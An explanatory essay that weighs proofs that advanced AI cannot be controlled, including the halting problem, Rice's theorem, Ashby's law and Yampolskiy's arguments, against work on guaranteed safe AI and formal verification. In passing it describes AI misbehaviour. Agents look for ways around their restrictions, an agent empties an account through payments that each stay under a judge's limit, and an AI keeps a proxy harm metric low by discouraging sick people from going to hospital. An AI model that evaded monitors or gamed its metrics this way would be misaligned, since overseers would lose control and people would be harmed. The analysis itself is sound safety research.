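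## Can it be proved that advanced AI is uncontrollable?

Experiments and incidents show how well people have controlled particular AI systems, but future systems may differ. Some researchers have therefore looked for a proof that would apply to every sufficiently advanced AI, whatever its design. Whether they have found one depends on what they mean by control.

In engineering, a system is controllable if its operator can move it from any state to any other by choosing suitable inputs. Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman devised a test for linear systems, in which the next state is Ax + Bu, where x is a list of n numbers describing the current state, u is the operator's input, and A and B are fixed matrices (tables of numbers). The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, so that the inputs can push the state in n independent directions.

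Suppose an engineer controls a trolley on a rail. Its state is its position and speed. Each second, the position changes by the current speed, and the engineer can then change the speed by any amount. B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1), which point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the trolley is controllable. To move it five metres and stop it there, the engineer speeds it up by five metres per second and brakes by the same amount a second later. If the state also included the speed of a second trolley that the engineer could not affect, the rank would still be 2 but n would be 3, so the system would fail the test.

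Nobody can apply this test to an AI agent that runs on a language model. The agent's state includes the text it has read, the files it has changed and its effects on the outside world, and no known equation describes how all of these change together. The system is also far from linear, since changing one word of an instruction can change everything the agent does next. Engineers have related tests for nonlinear systems, but those need equations too.

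Passing the test wouldn't make an agent safe either. A controllable trolley can reach any speed, including one that derails it. People who worry about AI mostly want to keep a system out of certain states, which is different from being able to steer it into any state.

### The halting-problem argument

The best-known impossibility argument comes from computer science. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no program can reliably contain a superintelligence. They generously assume that people can state perfectly what counts as harm, and ask whether a program could then determine if another program will cause harm.

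The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will finish or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would finish if it were given its own text. If the checker's result is yes, the second program runs forever, and if the result is no, it stops. When the second program is given its own text, the checker's result is wrong either way, so the checker cannot exist.

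Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would solve this impossible problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
3. The new program causes harm if T finishes, and causes none if T runs forever.
4. A perfect harm-checker could therefore tell whether T finishes, by checking the new program.
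5. No program can do that for every T and I, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

For example, mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. T could be a short program that tries the even numbers in turn and stops if it finds an exception. To determine whether the new program is harmful, the checker would have to answer the mathematicians' question, which is still unsolved.

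Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from harm to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. No checker can correctly decide such a property for all programs. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. Alfonseca and colleagues also apply the theorem to intelligence, and conclude that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

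### What the theorem leaves open

These proofs are correct, but they rule out only a checker that answers correctly for every program. They apply to a twenty-line program as much as to a superintelligence, so they do not show that control gets harder as AI becomes more capable.

Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly. They call a system containable only if some strategy blocks it when it would do harm and lets it act the rest of the time. A sealed box that blocked everything would prevent all harm but would not meet this definition. Neither would a checker that blocks any program it cannot prove safe. Such a checker would refuse to run the program about even numbers, and the refusal would hurt nobody. Many programming languages already reject some programs that would run correctly, because the software that checks them cannot prove that they will.

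A time limit also avoids the contradiction. Someone can find out whether a program does harm in its first million steps by running it for that many steps in a simulation. The difficulty is then practical, because the simulation has to include the people and computers that the program would affect.

Developers can also avoid this problem by restricting the design. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, but point out that developers can start with components that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For instance, a standard neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so it always finishes. In principle, someone could check its response to every possible input, but an input of just 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has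 roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values, which is far too many to check.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears. A judge program examines it and, if it breaks the rules, replaces it with a harmless default. The judge assesses each output after it is produced, so it doesn't have to predict what the model will do. But they warn that the guarantee can fail when somebody runs the model in a loop, as an agent does. If the judge allows any payment below $1,000, for example, an agent could empty an account with fifty payments of $900 without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the judge would have to consider the whole series of payments, and the agent would need a forced stopping point so that the series ended.

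Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify limited kinds of software, such as train-scheduling systems. But they argue that to help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, a superintelligence would have to run unrestricted programs and take in information about the whole world.

This is a claim about what makes AI useful, and their theorem does not prove it. For example, an AI system could design a vaccine without permission to manufacture it. But the reply does answer a developer who says that it only has to verify its own model, not every program. If the model can run any program it is given, verifying how it behaves on every input raises the halting problem again.

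They also concede that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are right to trust most of them, but they doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence. The doubt is reasonable, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways around their restrictions, which ordinary software does not do. But this doubt is based on how such systems behave, not on computability theory.

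### Systems that change themselves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle any kind of intellectual task. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AI to finite machines that always halt does not solve the verification problem. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but may take far too long. Chess, for example, is finite but has around 10⁴⁴ positions. Checking that a property holds on every possible finite system is impossible even in principle, as Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

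Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma from this. No verifier can be sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it approves every safe one) and tractable (it answers in a reasonable time) all at once. For an AI that rewrites itself, he applies Rice's theorem to the change instead of the system, and proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He thinks having a second AGI supervise the first does not help, because somebody would have to verify the supervisor too.

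The trilemma still allows a verifier that is sound and fast but rejects many safe systems, which is what a cautious developer would want. A developer could also install a change only if it came with a proof that the safety property would survive. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such methods exist but says they sacrifice the system's generality. However, his definition of "narrow" covers any system that has stopped changing what it computes, which would include a chatbot with fixed weights even if it could discuss every subject taught at a university. He also does not claim to have shown that self-modifying systems are unsafe, only that no algorithm can certify once and for all that they will stay safe.

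His result does matter for a company that wants its AI to improve itself quickly. Each proof takes time, so a competitor that skipped the proofs could make more changes.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Another argument for uncontrollability starts from the number of responses available to an overseer. In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things), stated the law of requisite variety. Suppose 64 different disturbances can affect a system, a regulator has eight possible responses, and any two disturbances met with the same response lead to different outcomes. The regulator then has to use at least one response for eight or more disturbances, and those produce at least eight different outcomes. To hold the system to a single outcome, the regulator would need 64 responses.

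| Responses available | Fewest possible outcomes from 64 disturbances |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 32 | 2 |
| 64 | 1 |

An advanced AI could presumably do far more things than a person could respond to one by one. But the law applies to the whole regulator, including any machines the person uses. Operators of a nuclear plant, for example, rely on automatic systems to make most of the adjustments when temperatures change. Overseers can use AI in the same way, provided they can trust it to choose the right response, which is the problem scalable oversight tries to solve.

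The law's assumption can also fail. For example, cutting the power to an isolated computer ends all 64 disturbances in the same way, so one response is enough. And an overseer rarely needs to force a single outcome, so eight responses are enough if all eight remaining outcomes are acceptable.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) draws on a related theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which holds that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But the theorem describes the best possible regulator, and a worse one may be good enough. A farmer can keep a bull in a field with a strong fence without understanding how the bull thinks. A superintelligence, though, might find a weakness in its containment that people had never considered.

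Ashby also observed that a regulator that reacts only to errors can never be perfect, because an error has to occur before it can respond. A thermostat, for example, has to let a room cool slightly before it turns on the heating. This is harmless in a house, but an overseer cannot wait for an irreversible disaster before responding.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the broadest case that advanced AI is uncontrollable. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and concludes that it cannot do so completely. He distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger wants it to stop:

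| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it thinks the passenger would benefit from exercise |

A car under explicit control follows orders but may get its passenger killed, while a car under delegated control may keep the passenger healthy but makes the decisions itself. Yampolskiy regards the other two types of control as compromises that trade some safety for some control, or the reverse, and guarantee neither.

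This usefully describes a real tension, but his proof covers much less. To show that explicit control is impossible, he imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" Obeying that order would mean disobeying, so the AI fails to follow it whatever it does. This proves that no machine can obey every possible sentence, but soldiers can't either, and armies still function. A machine that replied that the order made no sense and waited for another would be under control in every way that matters to its owner.

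Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is philosophical. Some researchers have proposed an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He replies that those wishes would belong to a different, improved humanity, so the people alive today would be neither safe nor in control. This is a good reason to be wary of handing everything over to an AI at once. It is less convincing against modest delegation, since a patient who asks a doctor what a well-informed person would choose has not handed control to a stranger.

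Yampolskiy then collects impossibility results from other fields, many of which are theorems. One concerns software that classifies people, for example as likely or unlikely to repay a loan. Unless the software is perfect or the groups being compared repay at the same rate, it cannot have the same false positive and false negative rates for each group and also make a positive result equally likely to be correct for each. Other theorems show that no ranking of possible future populations can satisfy every principle that seems obviously right.

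He argues that solving the control problem would require solving these unsolvable problems. That is true only if control requires a perfect solution to each of them. A bank can choose which kind of fairness matters most, and nobody needs a complete theory of population ethics to stop an agent from copying itself to another computer. The theorems still show that an AI cannot satisfy everybody's values at once, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to program it with the right values.

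The rest of his evidence is inductive. It includes past failures of AI systems, the observation that all engineered things can fail, and expert opinions, many of them from blogs and interviews. Such evidence can make a conclusion more likely but cannot prove that something is impossible.

Yampolskiy concedes that developers could in theory get around Rice's theorem by designing an AI for safety from the start, but he estimates a 91% probability that the first general AI will not come from people who do this. He noticed that a major machine-learning conference had more than 10,000 attendees while a safety workshop there might have 100, and he assumed that safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others. That gives them about a 9% chance of building general AI first. The calculation is weak evidence, because a few large companies build the most advanced systems and workshop attendance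 does not measure what those companies do. His conclusion may still be right, because the leading models are neural networks that nobody designed to be easy to verify.

Yampolskiy also quotes a proof that does not depend on intelligence or computability. Suppose somebody builds an AI and proves it safe. Another person could extract the program, remove its safety features and distribute the altered version so widely that nobody could withdraw it. The original would still be safe, but an unsafe version would also be available, so making one AI safe does not make all AI safe. This is essentially the problem with open-weight release.

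### Replies to the impossibility claims

Some of the best replies appear in Yampolskiy's own paper, which quotes his opponents at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every conceivable design, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also says "impossible" can mean either that a mathematical proof rules something out, given stated assumptions, or "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky is deeply pessimistic about whether people will control superintelligence in time, but his pessimism is of the second kind.

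Stuart Russell agrees that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, but he thinks controlling one that people design is a different task. This reply is stronger for designs that people understand than for today's models, whose developers choose the training process and then have to investigate what it produced.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the lack of a solution so far is weak evidence of impossibility. In his experience, researchers usually solve a clearly stated problem about algorithms within ten years or prove that it has no solution. He adds that a proof of impossibility would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems.

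Yampolskiy's best answer is that nobody has proved control is possible either. This is a fair challenge to a company that wants to build a superintelligence, though it does not support his thesis. An engineer who proposes a new kind of bridge has to show that it will stand. Yampolskiy also thinks partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. But a one-in-a-million risk is much better than a one-in-ten risk, and a standard of complete certainty treats both as equal failures.

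### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers want to use mathematical proof to make AI controllable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. The verifier has to approve every output before that output can affect the world.

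They argue that testing cannot provide this kind of assurance, citing ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They also compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed better theory.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, explain why a weaker party could use this method to control a stronger one. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, and no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program together with a proof that the program is safe, check the proof with a small, simple program, and refuse to run the AI's code if the check failed. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep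 control of the specification, and expect that the final programs will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent this approach, because these researchers would reject any program that comes without a proof. That may mean rejecting the most capable programs.

### Who verifies the world model?

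A proof about an AI's effects is only as reliable as the description of the world, or world model, it is based on. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a verified plan of n steps will be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million guarantees a probability of at least 99.9%. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to about 37%, even though the proof contains no mistake.

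Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to build a model of the physical world for formal verification. He adds that even with those rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. The AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal involving biology would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

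Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which would make the guarantee weaker but not misleading. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that they at least state theirs so that others can object. Both points are sound. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less persuasive, because a dangerous plan has to work only once, in circumstances the AI chooses, while a safety guarantee has to cover every action the AI might take. The AI's model of the world could also be accurate but impossible for people to understand or check.

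People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring the AI to be safe for a whole range of possible human behaviour, rather than predicting what each person will do. This avoids false confidence, but a wide enough range would include people who respond to harmless advice in disastrous ways, and the verifier might then reject almost everything.

Defining harm is a problem here, as it is for Scientist AI's guardrail. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it. If a developer used a measurable substitute, such as the number of hospital admissions, the AI might keep that number low by discouraging sick people from going to hospital, and the proof would still be valid. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that defining harm is difficult, but point out that most other approaches to AI safety also have to specify what the AI should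 do.

### What people have managed to prove

Narrower guarantees are much more realistic. For example, specifying that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials requires no theory of human welfare. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off switch. People have already built an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, with a formal proof of its properties, though it took enormous effort. Attackers have still broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

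AI is making such proofs easier to write. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which his team trained a neural network to add numbers, automatically extracted its method as ordinary code, and proved that the code works for all numbers. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested whether language models could write programs that provably meet a given specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% of those in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. These results show progress in writing proofs, which once took so much effort that it was a major obstacle, but not in choosing the specification, which the researchers supplied.

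Work on world models is less advanced. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a model of their surroundings which people can analyse formally. It cites earlier work that measured how far a simplified model departs from the original, but the complete system is still only a proposal. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe. Errors in what the system observes or remembers, or in how it evaluates a plan, can still lead to dangerous decisions, and these errors may persist when the system updates itself.

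A supporter of provable safety who replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepted most of its specific criticisms but thought that AI's growing mathematical ability would change what is practical. The results on writing verified code support this for software. For biology or human behaviour, better mathematics helps only if people also know the relevant facts.

Even a successful safety guarantee could fail after release, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the verifier or any other external safeguard. Tegmark and Omohundro propose to solve this with chips that run only programs with a proof of safety. This would extend control to computers the developer never sees, but only if every manufacturer of powerful chips took part, and it would not affect chips that people already own.
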